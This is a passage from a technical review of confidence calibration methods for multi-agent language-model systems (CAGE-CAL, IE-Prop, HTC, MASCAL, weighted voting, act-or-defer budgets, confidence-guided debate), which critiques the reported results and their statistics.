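- 16 numbers that represent the text of its answer.

Each edge between two agents has two values. The first indicates whether the topology let them communicate directly, and is always zero in the graph without communication. The second is the correlation between their results on the 20 most similar training questions, the same measure as in the earlier regression on pairs of agents. With only 20 questions, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.23 when the true correlation is zero, but CAGE-CAL keeps an edge for any correlation stronger than 0.05.

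Each graph also contains hyperedges, which are groups of agents that share a model family, a prompt or an answer, or that the topology exposed to one another. The graph without communication has no groups of the last kind. If five triage agents split 3–1–1, the three that answered "stay" form an answer group, but neither dissenter belongs to one, because a group needs at least two members.

A neural network updates each agent's numbers using those of its neighbours and groups, then pools them into one vector for the whole graph. This gives $h^T$ for the run with communication and $h^0$ for the run without it. A smaller network then estimates the probability that the team's answer is right from

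$$z=[\,h^T,\;h^0,\;h^T-h^0,\;b\,]$$

where $b$ is a code that identifies the benchmark. The difference $h^T-h^0$ is meant to represent the effect of communication. It adds no information, because the smaller network could compute it from the first two vectors, but supplying it may make the comparison easier to learn.

With $C=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{BCE}(\hat p,\tilde C)+0.4\,(\hat p-C)^2$$

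BCE is binary cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Its target $\tilde C$ is 0.95 for right answers and 0.05 for wrong ones, which discourages extreme probabilities. The second term is the Brier score. Huang and colleagues average the estimates of ten networks trained from different random starts. They then fit two more calibration curves for each benchmark and blend the results, so the final ECE also benefits from the kind of curve fitting described above.

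### Results and baselines

CAGE-CAL had the best average on all three measures.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.238 | 0.706 | 0.244 |
| Judge with a topology label | 0.236 | 0.713 | 0.240 |
| Boosted decision trees on summary statistics | 0.106 | 0.712 | 0.156 |
| GraphCal | 0.195 | 0.703 | 0.193 |
| DiscoUQ | 0.071 | 0.735 | 0.144 |
| CAGE-CAL | 0.056 | 0.836 | 0.112 |

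DiscoUQ, which uses features of the agents' disagreement, is the strongest baseline. GraphCal, another graph-based calibrator, has a higher ECE than the raw vote share. This is odd because Huang and colleagues report applying the same final curve fitting to every trained baseline as to CAGE-CAL.

The judge reads the question and all the agents' answers, then estimates the probability that the most common answer is right. On TruthfulQA, it ranked answers better than vote share did (AUROC 0.785 against 0.712), but its ECE was 0.549. The judge's ECE is a poor basis for comparison because Huang and colleagues didn't fit a curve to its estimates.

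Adding a topology label to the judge's prompt raised AUROC by less than a point, which is within the variation between runs. The label was a short phrase such as "chain (sequential)", and the prompt didn't specify which agents had read which answers. AUROC is also averaged over topologies, so it wouldn't improve if the judge lowered its confidence in every chain. A judge might therefore still be able to use a fuller record of the communication.

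Huang and colleagues also tested four scores that need no training. Answer entropy and DiverseAgentEntropy both had an AUROC of 0.719, MATU had 0.596 and average log-probability had 0.556, all below the vote share. Their version of MATU used the answers from one panel instead of conversations from repeated runs, so the MATU result isn't a test of the original method.

### How much does the graph explain?

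The paper attributes CAGE-CAL's gains to "modeling a counterfactual dependence shift", meaning the change in the agents' dependence from when they answer alone to after they communicate. The ablation, which adds the parts one at a time, supports a different explanation.

| Version | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on summary statistics, no graph | 0.748 | 0.080 |
| Graph of the observed run | 0.813 | 0.070 |
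| Adding the graph without communication | 0.819 | 0.068 |
| Adding the groups | 0.826 | 0.068 |
| Adding the final training loss | 0.836 | 0.056 |

The graph of the observed run accounts for 6.5 of the 8.8 points gained in AUROC. The comparison with independent answers adds 0.6 points, less than the variation between the three sets of runs.

Results for independent panels also suggest that communication isn't the main reason for CAGE-CAL's lead over DiscoUQ. Agents in these panels don't communicate, so the observed graph and the comparison graph are the same, and there is no shift to measure. Yet in a test that left independent panels out of training, CAGE-CAL's AUROC on them was 0.842, compared with 0.749 for DiscoUQ. This lead of 9 points is close to its average lead of 10 points over the five topologies.

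The observed graph contains the pattern of communication, the text of the answers, and the correlations from similar training questions. GraphCal, which encodes the graph without those correlations, reached an AUROC of only 0.703. The two methods differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that much of the useful information comes from the training questions.

That information may be mostly about difficulty. The AUROC for each benchmark gives some evidence.

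| Benchmark | Vote share | DiscoUQ | CAGE-CAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.830 | 0.832 | 0.840 |
| TriviaQA | 0.819 | 0.822 | 0.861 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.712 | 0.719 | 0.797 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.618 | 0.641 | 0.777 |
| BBH | 0.662 | 0.659 | 0.905 |

The largest gains are on BBH, which has 23 tasks, and MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects. There, a calibrator can improve its ranking by recognising which task or subject a question belongs to. Suppose the panel is right on 95% of questions in half of the BBH tasks and 50% in the other half. Its overall accuracy is then 72.5%, the same as the independent panel's in the experiment. A score based only on which half a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for the vote share.

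CAGE-CAL could identify a task from the form of its answers or from how the agents' results correlate on similar questions. The benchmark code is less likely to explain the better ranking, because it is the same for every question within a benchmark. The code can help set the probabilities, but a new benchmark would not have one.

Evidence from single agents also suggests that the task alone helps predict success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents' estimates before starting a task tended to separate success from failure better than their estimates after reviewing the finished work, although the difference was not always significant. A useful baseline for CAGE-CAL would combine the vote share with the panel's accuracy on the same 20 training questions. Huang and colleagues don't report this baseline, so we can't tell how much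 the graph adds to an estimate of difficulty.

### Topologies left out of training

Huang and colleagues also trained each calibrator on four topologies and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for every topology. CAGE-CAL's mean AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.822 and its ECE rose from 0.056 to 0.066. DiscoUQ's AUROC fell from 0.735 to 0.723, but its ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.158. DiscoUQ's ranking therefore transferred to unseen topologies about as well as CAGE-CAL's, but its probabilities transferred less well.

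The left-out topology may not have been completely new to CAGE-CAL, because the correlations in the observed graph come from training questions run under the same topology. Without marked runs of the new topology, CAGE-CAL would have to omit these correlations or take them from another topology. The paper doesn't explain what was done for the left-out topology. The benchmarks, models and prompts were also the same in training and testing, so the result doesn't show that the calibrator would work on a new task or with new agents.

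Using CAGE-CAL also requires a second run without communication. A two-round debate already includes one, but in a chain of twenty agents the extra run doubles the number of calls. Comparing the two runs added only 0.6 points of AUROC, so a team might reasonably leave the comparison out. However, Huang and colleagues didn't test the final version without it.

### Choosing among five topologies

Calibrated probabilities can also help choose between answers. CAGE-SELECT runs all five topologies on each question and returns the answer with the highest CAGE-CAL probability. Its accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 65.2% for using the best fixed topology on each benchmark and 65.0% for choosing the answer with the largest vote share.

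Almost all of the gain came from BBH, where accuracy rose from 76.0% to 81.8%, and MMLU-Pro, where it rose from 46.9% to 50.3%. The other three benchmarks gained less than a point each. The 1,479 test cases included only about 490 different questions, each appearing three times. Huang and colleagues don't give a margin of error for the two-point gain.

Running all five topologies takes 115 model calls per question with twenty agents (fifteen in the tree), compared with 40 for the debate alone. Some answers could be reused because the first round of the debate repeats the independent panel.

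Choosing a design before running it would take less compute. *GNNs as Predictors of Agentic Workflow Performances* (2025) trained graph networks to predict a workflow's performance without executing it. This made the search for better workflows 125 times faster but lowered performance by 0.1 on average. That loss is considerable, because the chosen workflows were only 0.11 better than random choices.

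### Learning when to trust another agent

PropUQ-MAS, the rule that passes risk from message to message, can never lower an agent's risk because of what it has read. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, train a calibrator called IE-Prop that can. It reads each pair of messages, the sender's and the receiver's, and estimates two effects on the receiver's risk: $\delta^{(0)}$ if the sender was right and $\delta^{(1)}$ if it was wrong. The receiver's risk is

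$$\hat r_v=\sigma\!\left(b_v+\sum_p\Bigl[(1-\hat r_p)\,\delta^{(0)}_{pv}+\hat r_p\,\delta^{(1)}_{pv}\Bigr]\right)$$

where $b_v$ comes from the receiver's own confidence, $\hat r_p$ is the sender's risk, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Suppose a triage agent has a risk of 0.30 by itself, $\delta^{(0)}=-1$ and $\delta^{(1)}=1.5$. Reading a sender with a risk of 0.2 lowers the agent's risk to 0.21, while reading one with a risk of 0.6 raises it to 0.41.

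The tests used four-agent teams of Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The table shows the AUROC for the final answer on GSM8K and MedQA, averaged over three kinds of confidence signal.

| Topology | PropUQ-MAS | IE-Prop |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.571 | 0.646 |
| Fully connected | 0.638 | 0.685 |
| Hierarchical | 0.661 | 0.727 |

IE-Prop's lead averages 8 points with the two smaller models and 2 points with the largest, so the lead may be small for stronger agents. Training IE-Prop also requires a correctness label for every agent's output, not just the final answer.

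IE-Prop's lead over PropUQ-MAS mostly disappeared on new tasks. When Ganguly and colleagues trained IE-Prop on two benchmarks and tested it on a third, the difference between the methods was statistically unclear in seven of nine comparisons. Each method led in one of the remaining two. PropUQ-MAS needs no training, so it is the safer choice when no marked answers exist for the task.

### Tests on new tasks

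Labeled runs are also expensive to collect for single-agent calibrators, so the HTC method, from *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026), uses a simple model. It computes 48 statistics from the token probabilities of an agent's run and combines them with logistic regression into a probability of success. The statistics describe how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, its values at the beginning and end, and the length of the run. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, HTC had lower average error than neural networks when only 100 to 400 runs were available.

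The table compares a calibrator trained on other benchmarks with one trained on the target benchmark. All figures are for the version that selects a subset of the statistics.

| Training and test benchmarks | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained on target | ECE, transferred | ECE, trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA to HotpotQA | 0.732 | 0.729 | 0.070 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA to GPQA | 0.629 | 0.706 | 0.304 | 0.102 |
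| MMLU-Pro to MATH500 | 0.792 | 0.816 | 0.081 | 0.048 |
| MMLU-Pro to Humanity's Last Exam | 0.645 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.031 |
| Seven benchmarks to GAIA | 0.647 | 0.686 | 0.118 | 0.142 |

Transfer worked well between two sets of factual questions. When the calibrator was trained on MMLU-Pro and tested on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, its ranking was as good as with direct training, but its probabilities were badly wrong, probably because it was fitted to the higher success rate of the easier benchmark. DiscoUQ's ranking also remained usable on new topologies when its probabilities did not. In such cases, a modest number of marked answers from the new task could be enough to fit a new calibration curve.

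Zhang and colleagues call the calibrator trained on seven benchmarks general because it had the lowest ECE on GAIA, a test of planning and tool use. But it did worse than direct training on the other two measures. Its Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from giving every answer a probability of 0.5.

### Training the agents to report calibrated confidence

Another approach trains the agents themselves. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one agent answers part of a question and passes its answer, evidence and confidence to the next. The method, MASCAL, uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and accurate confidence. It computes confidence from the model's scores for two chosen tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, instead of having the model write a number.

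With Qwen3-8B agents searching for facts across several documents, MASCAL answered 59.0% of questions correctly, compared with 47.5% for agents trained only to answer correctly. The AUROC of the final confidence rose from 0.627 to 0.818. The second agent evidently used the first agent's confidence, since replacing it with random numbers lowered accuracy to 49.3%.

MASCAL also ranked answers well on chains longer than those it was trained on. On questions with four steps, its AUROC was 0.756 and its Brier score was 0.174, slightly lower than on the shorter chains. Fan and colleagues treat the stable Brier score as a sign that calibration carries over. But accuracy on these questions was only 20.2%, and giving every answer a probability of 0.202 would have produced a better Brier score, 0.161.

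### When the agents change

A trained calibrator can also become outdated when the model changes, even if the task stays the same. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) trained confidence estimators on runs of a base model and tested them after reinforcement learning had changed the model's behaviour. The existing estimators, including HTC, generally did poorly, and the study attributes this mainly to the change in behaviour. The study's own method, which adapts to the new model, averaged an AUROC of 0.721 and an ECE of 0.069 over four datasets, although HTC had the higher AUROC on one.

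*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) presents a method that estimates confidence from a single run of one agent, without training, labeled runs or token probabilities. On software engineering and other agent tasks, it was better calibrated than stated confidence. With a trained calibrator, a team that often changes its models or prompts has to label new answers after each change.

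## Weighted voting and the decision to accept or defer

A calibrator fitted to plurality answers estimates the probability that the plurality answer is right. That estimate no longer applies if the team switches to a weighted vote, a judge or the last agent's answer. Suppose the triage tool's agents split 3–1–1 in 100 past cases, and the plurality answer was right in 70. A judge now reads the five answers in each case and overrules the plurality in 20 cases. The judge is right in 15 of those 20 (75%), and the plurality was right in the other 5. The judge is therefore also right in 65 of the 80 cases where it agrees with the plurality (81%), so the old estimate of 70% is too low for both groups.

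### Weighting votes by log-odds

Suppose several agents choose independently between two options that are equally likely beforehand, and agent $i$ is right with probability $p_i$. By Bayes' rule, each vote multiplies the odds of the option it supports by $p_i/(1-p_i)$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(A\text{ is right})}{\Pr(B\text{ is right})}=\sum_{i\text{ votes }A}w_i-\sum_{i\text{ votes }B}w_i,\qquad w_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

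The option with the larger total is more likely to be right. The difference between the totals gives the probability that it is, and this probability is the answer's score. An agent that guesses at random gets a weight of zero.

With accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the weighted vote always returns the strong agent's answer. It is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple majority. The other two agents affect only the score. If both disagree with the strong agent, the difference in weight is 1.39, which corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, so the answer is right with probability 0.8. If one agrees, the probability is 0.90, and if both do, it is 0.95.

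The sum counts evidence twice if the weaker agents read the strong agent's answer first. Suppose each copies it half the time and otherwise answers independently. Their measured accuracy rises to 0.75, so if all three agree, the formula gives odds of 9 × 3 × 3 = 81, or 98.8%. But a weaker agent now agrees with the strong one 80% of the time when the strong one is right and 70% when it is wrong, so the correct odds are 9 × (8/7)² = 11.8, or 92%. If both weaker agents disagree with the strong one, the formula gives 50%, but the correct figure is 80%. Log-odds weights are therefore safest when applied to answers the agents gave before communicating.

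### Confidence in debates and across models

Two early systems used confidence to influence the debate itself. In ReConcile (2023), agents stated their confidence, and the other agents read it in their prompts. *DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) computed confidence from token probabilities and either wrote it into the prompt or used it to scale the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. In three-agent debates with Mistral-7B, mean accuracy rose from 53% to at most 55%. With a perfect confidence score taken from the answer key, it reached 67% with attention scaling but only 57% when the score was written into the prompt. Better confidence scores would therefore improve accuracy only to the extent that the agents use them.

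Comparing token probabilities between different models is harder, because one model may assign higher probabilities than another to everything it writes. Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems*, have every model score every answer. If answer $Y_j$ has $T_j$ tokens and there are $N$ models, its score is

$$\mathrm{Score}(Y_j)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_j}\log P_i(Y_j\mid x)$$

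In a debate, $x$ also includes the earlier messages. Suppose one model scores its own answer at −0.1 per token, but the other two score it at −1.2 and −1.4, for a mean of −0.9. A second answer scores −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5, so it is chosen with a mean of −0.4. Agrawal and colleagues call the score "calibrated" because the same models score every answer, but it isn't the probability that an answer is correct.

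They use the score only when no answer has a clear majority. The table compares this method with breaking ties at random for Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows the best result possible from choosing among the answers.

| Setting | Random tie-break | Likelihood tie-break | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, debate | 81.0% | 84.9% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K, three answers per model | 76.2% | 77.2% | 89.5% |
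| ARC, one answer per model | 83.9% | 89.0% | 94.6% |
| Six MMLU subjects, debate | 55.6% | 58.0% | 75.9% |
| Six MMLU subjects, one answer per model | 54.5% | 56.5% | 72.2% |

The MMLU figures are averages of the published subject results. The paper reports a gain of 3.4 points for the last row, but these averages give a gain of only 2.0. On GSM8K, nine answers from Qwen alone scored 82.6%, so mixing the models without a debate was worse than using the best one alone.

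The method improves the answer, but the experiments don't test whether its score separates right team answers from wrong ones. Three models need nine scoring passes and ten need a hundred, although each pass takes much less time than writing a new answer. Agrawal and colleagues leave majority answers unchanged because they consider it very unlikely that all the models would give the same wrong answer. The correlated errors described earlier make that assumption doubtful.

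Choosing the answer with the best score also makes the score look better than it should. Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time and state a confidence of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 at random. Always choosing the most confident answer raises mean confidence from 0.70 to 0.77 but leaves accuracy at 70%. *LUQ* (2024), which selects the least uncertain of several models, notes that this always lowers the uncertainty score but does not necessarily make the text more factual. With one uncertainty measure, the selected texts scored 43.3% for factuality, against 47.2% for the best single model. Scores may be too favourable for the same reason when UMAS chooses one of five runs or CAGE-SELECT chooses one of five topologies.

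### Weights from past performance

An aggregator can weigh agents' answers by measured reliability instead of self-reported confidence. *Roundtable Policy* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps a table of how well each of nine models has done in each subject. A committee of LLM graders scores past answers from −100 to 100 and gives each score an uncertainty. For a new question, an aggregator model reads the nine answers along with the table and writes a combined answer. The aggregator decides how much to rely on the table, since no formula sets the weights.

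The table shows results on the science questions, where gains are relative to the average single model.

| Method | Tokens per task | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4,830 | 5.0% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 4,830 | 3.7% |
| Debate | 14,510 | 11.0% |
| Mixture-of-Agents (a network of agents) | 15,310 | 13.4% |
| Roundtable Policy | 5,360 | 13.0% |

Roundtable Policy scored 1.4 to 6.2 points higher than the best single model in each of eight subjects, but in biology it scored below eight of the nine models. It also requires enough graded history. With only one round, its combined answers were worse than the average single model's.

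The same kind of LLM committee builds the record and grades the final answers, so the method might just learn the graders' preferences. Yao and colleagues repeated the grading with four other small models, and Roundtable Policy still ranked first on the science questions with all four. The uncertainties in the table describe each model's past work. The experiments show improved answers but don't test these uncertainties as a score for the combined answer.

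Past reliability can also mislead when the questions change. Suppose the accuracy of the 0.9 agent drops to 0.6 on new questions, the same as the other two. The old weights still let it outvote them, so the team is right 60% of the time, compared with 65% for a simple majority. When the other two both disagree with it, the formula still gives its answer a probability of 0.8, but the true probability is 0.4.

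*Good Enough is Better* proposes the Robust Satisficing Ensemble for this problem. Robust satisficing usually means accepting a "good enough" loss $\tau$ on the training data and choosing weights $w$ that keep the loss from rising quickly as the data change. In its general form, it looks for the smallest $\kappa$ such that

$$\mathrm{loss}_Q(w)\le\tau+\kappa\,d(Q,P)\quad\text{for every }Q$$

where $P$ is the training distribution and $d$ measures how far a new distribution $Q$ is from it. Finding the worst $Q$ normally requires a slow search, but the paper derives a formula for it using a quadratic approximation of the risk. It reports better results than three established methods for shifted data (GroupDRO, IRM and SRM) on text classification and agent tasks. That is evidence of better answers under shift, not of a better confidence score.

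### When most agents are faulty

Weighting can also give one bad agent too much influence. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) shows that a single corrupted judge can bias an ordinary panel score without limit. Classical protocols can reach agreement only if fewer than a third of the components are "Byzantine", meaning that they may fail in arbitrary ways, including by sending false information.

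In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) test a confidence-weighted rule on teams of seven agents, six of them faulty. Each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The team then returns the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. One agent with a confidence of 0.81 would therefore beat six that agree on another answer at 0.80. If the agents were independent and their confidences calibrated, log-odds weighting would favour the six by about 960 to 1 on a two-option question.

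Confidence came either from the agent's statement or from a classifier trained on its hidden states. The table shows how often the team's answer was right on GSM8K and on XSTest, a set of safety questions. The last column shows the share of agents that ended with the right answer when confidence came from hidden states. This share was the same on both benchmarks.

| Topology | Stated, GSM8K | Stated, XSTest | Hidden states, both | Agents right, hidden states |
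|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 90% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Star with the sound agent at the centre | 100% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Tree | 100% | 20% | 100% | 57% |
| Chain | 100% | 40% | 100% | 43% |
| Star with a faulty centre | 90% | 20% | 100% | 29% |

The last column seems to count only the sound agent and its direct neighbours. In the chain, three of seven agents end up right, and in the star with a faulty centre, two do. The topology affects how many agents adopt the right answer but not the team's answer, because the final rule compares all seven agents.

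These perfect scores are weak evidence of protection against faulty agents. Each benchmark had only ten questions, which the researchers chose because a stronger model did well on them and a weaker one did badly. The "faulty" agents ran the weaker model, so a classifier that recognised which model wrote an answer could do as well as one that recognised right answers. With stated confidence, 59% to 70% of the agents were right on GSM8K before any exchange, so most of the six faulty agents were often right too. An agent that lied could also claim a confidence of 1. The method improves the answer in this narrow test, but the team results don't establish whether the winning confidence is a good score.

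### From a score to a decision

If the score is a calibrated probability $p$, the threshold for accepting an answer follows from the costs. Accepting costs $(1-p)C_{\text{wrong}}$ on average, and sending the case to a reliable reviewer costs $C_{\text{review}}$. Accepting is cheaper if

$$p>1-\frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{wrong}}}$$

For the triage tool, if one wrong decision is as bad as the cost of 50 reviews, the threshold is 0.98.

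For other scores, one ranks cases already marked right or wrong by their score and chooses the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping errors below a limit. *CUSP* (2026), which studies models that read images and text, reports that ranking multi-agent runs by the entropy of their pooled answers worked best for deciding which to reject. Strict limits require many marked cases, whatever the score. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of accepted answers are wrong, one needs 149 accepted cases with no errors, and more if one tries several thresholds on the same cases.

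Below the threshold, the system can add another round or defer to a person. If another round corrects a share $r$ of wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of right ones, it raises accuracy only if $(1-p)r>ps$, or

$$p<\frac{r}{r+s}$$

For Huang and colleagues' debate, this limit is 0.90 on GSM8K and 0.30 on TruthfulQA, based on the rates given earlier. The limits are only illustrative, because those rates are for individual agents. But they suggest that an answer with a probability of 0.5 may need another round of debate if the question is arithmetic, and a human reviewer if the question invites misconceptions.

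### A budget for wrong decisions

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds a guarantee to such a rule. The user sets a budget $\beta$ for the share of all cases in which the system acts and is wrong. This share differs from the error rate among accepted answers. For example, a system that accepts 10% of cases and gets half of those wrong uses a budget of only 5%.

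Three agents debate for up to four rounds. After each round, the system averages their probabilities for each option and takes the top option as its current answer. It summarises the debate by that option's probability and its lead over the next one. It then finds the $k$ debates on marked questions with the most similar summaries and computes the share $\hat q_{t,k}$ in which the answer was right. A lower bound on the chance that the current answer is right is

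$$L_t=\max_{k\in\mathcal K}\left[\hat q_{t,k}-b_{t,k}-\sqrt{\frac{\log(T|\mathcal K|/\delta)}{2k}}\,\right]$$

The term $b_{t,k}$ allows for differences between the current debate and its neighbours, and the square root allows for random variation in a sample of size $k$. The system acts as soon as $L_t\ge1-\alpha$. If no round meets this threshold, it defers after the last one.

Checking after every round requires a correction because each check is another chance for the bound to be too high by luck, and the system stops when the bound is high. With $T=4$ rounds and three values of $k$ (128, 256 and 512), there are 12 checks. If each had a 3% chance of giving a bound that is too high, the chance of at least one such error could reach 36%. Dividing $\delta=0.03$ among the 12 checks keeps the total chance of error to at most 3%, but widens the margin at $k=512$ from 0.059 to 0.077.

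The chance of acting on a wrong answer is then at most $\delta+\alpha+\varepsilon$, which the user sets equal to $\beta$. This requires four assumptions:

- The marked questions and the new ones come from the same distribution.
- The system computes its answer and summary only from the debate so far.
- The allowance $b_{t,k}$ is large enough to cover the real differences between neighbouring debates.
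- Whenever the summary indicates an answer reliable enough to act on, the full transcript would not lower its chance of being right by more than $\varepsilon$.

The fourth condition is hard to meet. The two-number summary can look excellent even when the transcript contains a clear misreading of when the chest pain began. Wang and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.02 and describe checks that can detect a bad summary but can't prove that a summary is good. Each violation adds its own probability to the bound.

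Small budgets also require a lot of data. Even if all 512 neighbours were right and $b_{t,k}$ were zero, the bound could not exceed 0.923, so with the paper's settings the budget $\beta$ must be at least 0.127. A budget of 0.05, split into 0.01 for $\delta$, 0.01 for $\varepsilon$ and 0.03 for $\alpha$, would require about 3,900 neighbours, all of them right.

The agents in the experiments were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B.

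| Benchmark | Error if the system accepts everything | Budget | Accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic) | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% |
| BBH | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% |
| MuSR (long stories) | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 70.3% | 2.7% |
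| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 82.5% | 9.4% |

Every budget is larger than the error from accepting all final answers, so a system that never deferred would also have met it. Wang and colleagues highlight that the method used only 9% to 12% of the budget on the first four benchmarks, but this is largely because they chose each budget to keep use below 10% on held-out training data.

A simple threshold on the top option's probability, tuned to accept the same share of answers on those four benchmarks, had accuracy within half a point of the full method's. The full method's advantage is that its assumptions are explicit and the budget determines the threshold. It also saves computation, stopping after an average of 1.8 to 3.5 rounds on these benchmarks.

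### Debating only when the first answer looks doubtful

A score can also determine whether a debate starts. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes LASE, a system in which a leader first answers alone. The system then checks the probability of the least likely token and the highest next-token entropy within the final answer. If either crosses a threshold, another agent challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If the revision still looks doubtful, the leader consults a supporting agent and then, if necessary, an expert.

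The table shows accuracy and mean tokens per question. The ordinary debate has three agents and two rounds.

| Model and benchmark | One agent | Vote of seven | Debate | LASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MATH-500 | 80.0%, 700 | 86.4%, 5,200 | 74.8%, 11,800 | 87.2%, 1,100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GSM-Symbolic | 88.4%, 400 | 91.2%, 2,600 | 88.6%, 5,600 | 93.4%, 400 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MATH-500 | 73.0%, 1,000 | 73.8%, 7,300 | 73.8%, 16,100 | 74.2%, 1,800 |
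| GPT-4.1-mini, hardest MATH problems | 79.8%, 1,600 | 84.7%, 11,700 | 86.4%, 29,100 | 86.6%, 2,600 |

LASE matches or slightly beats the vote with about a fifth of the tokens. Its lead on MATH-500 is only two to four questions out of 500. Oddly, GPT-4.1-mini did better on the hardest problems than on the mixed set, so the marking or the answer format may have affected the results.

Yoa and colleagues prove that selective debate improves accuracy, but the proof assumes that consulted agents often give a right answer and that the leader benefits from it. Restricting debate to doubtful cases therefore isn't enough by itself to avoid the earlier martingale result, in which neutral exchanges don't favour the correct answer.

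The check also misses confident mistakes. On MATH-500, answers were right 85.5% of the time when their least probable token had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% of the time when it was below 0.5. If the system accepted every answer in the first group, about one in seven would be wrong.

*Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen, 2026) applies a similar check to each worker's reply to an orchestrator. The system draws four more samples of the reply and computes semantic entropy and semantic density, a measure of how close the samples' embeddings are. It accepts the reply if entropy is at most 1.1 and density is at least 0.8. Otherwise, the orchestrator usually asks again or consults another worker.

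| Benchmark | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 70% | 78% |
| TruthfulQA | 19% | 41% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 25% | 61% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 47% | 55% |
| MuSR | 73% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro law | 56% | 55% |
| GSM8K | 96% | 93% |
| MuSiQue | 55% | 45% |
| HotpotQA | 68% | 54% |

On the last two benchmarks, which require several facts, asking again corrected few errors and changed many correct answers to wrong ones. On StrategyQA, using either measure alone was worse than using neither. Most configurations ran only once. The team with the check could also make more attempts, which may account for some of its gains. Knowlton and colleagues describe the added computation only in words, but with four additional samples, each worker reply takes about five times as much computation to generate, before any second attempt.

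The entropy threshold is also lenient. Five samples that split 2–2–1 have an entropy of 1.055 and pass, and the small local workers had this same median entropy on StrategyQA. When GPT-5.4 replaced them, at least three quarters of replies had an entropy near zero, so few replies could fail the check, although more than a fifth of the system's final answers were still wrong.
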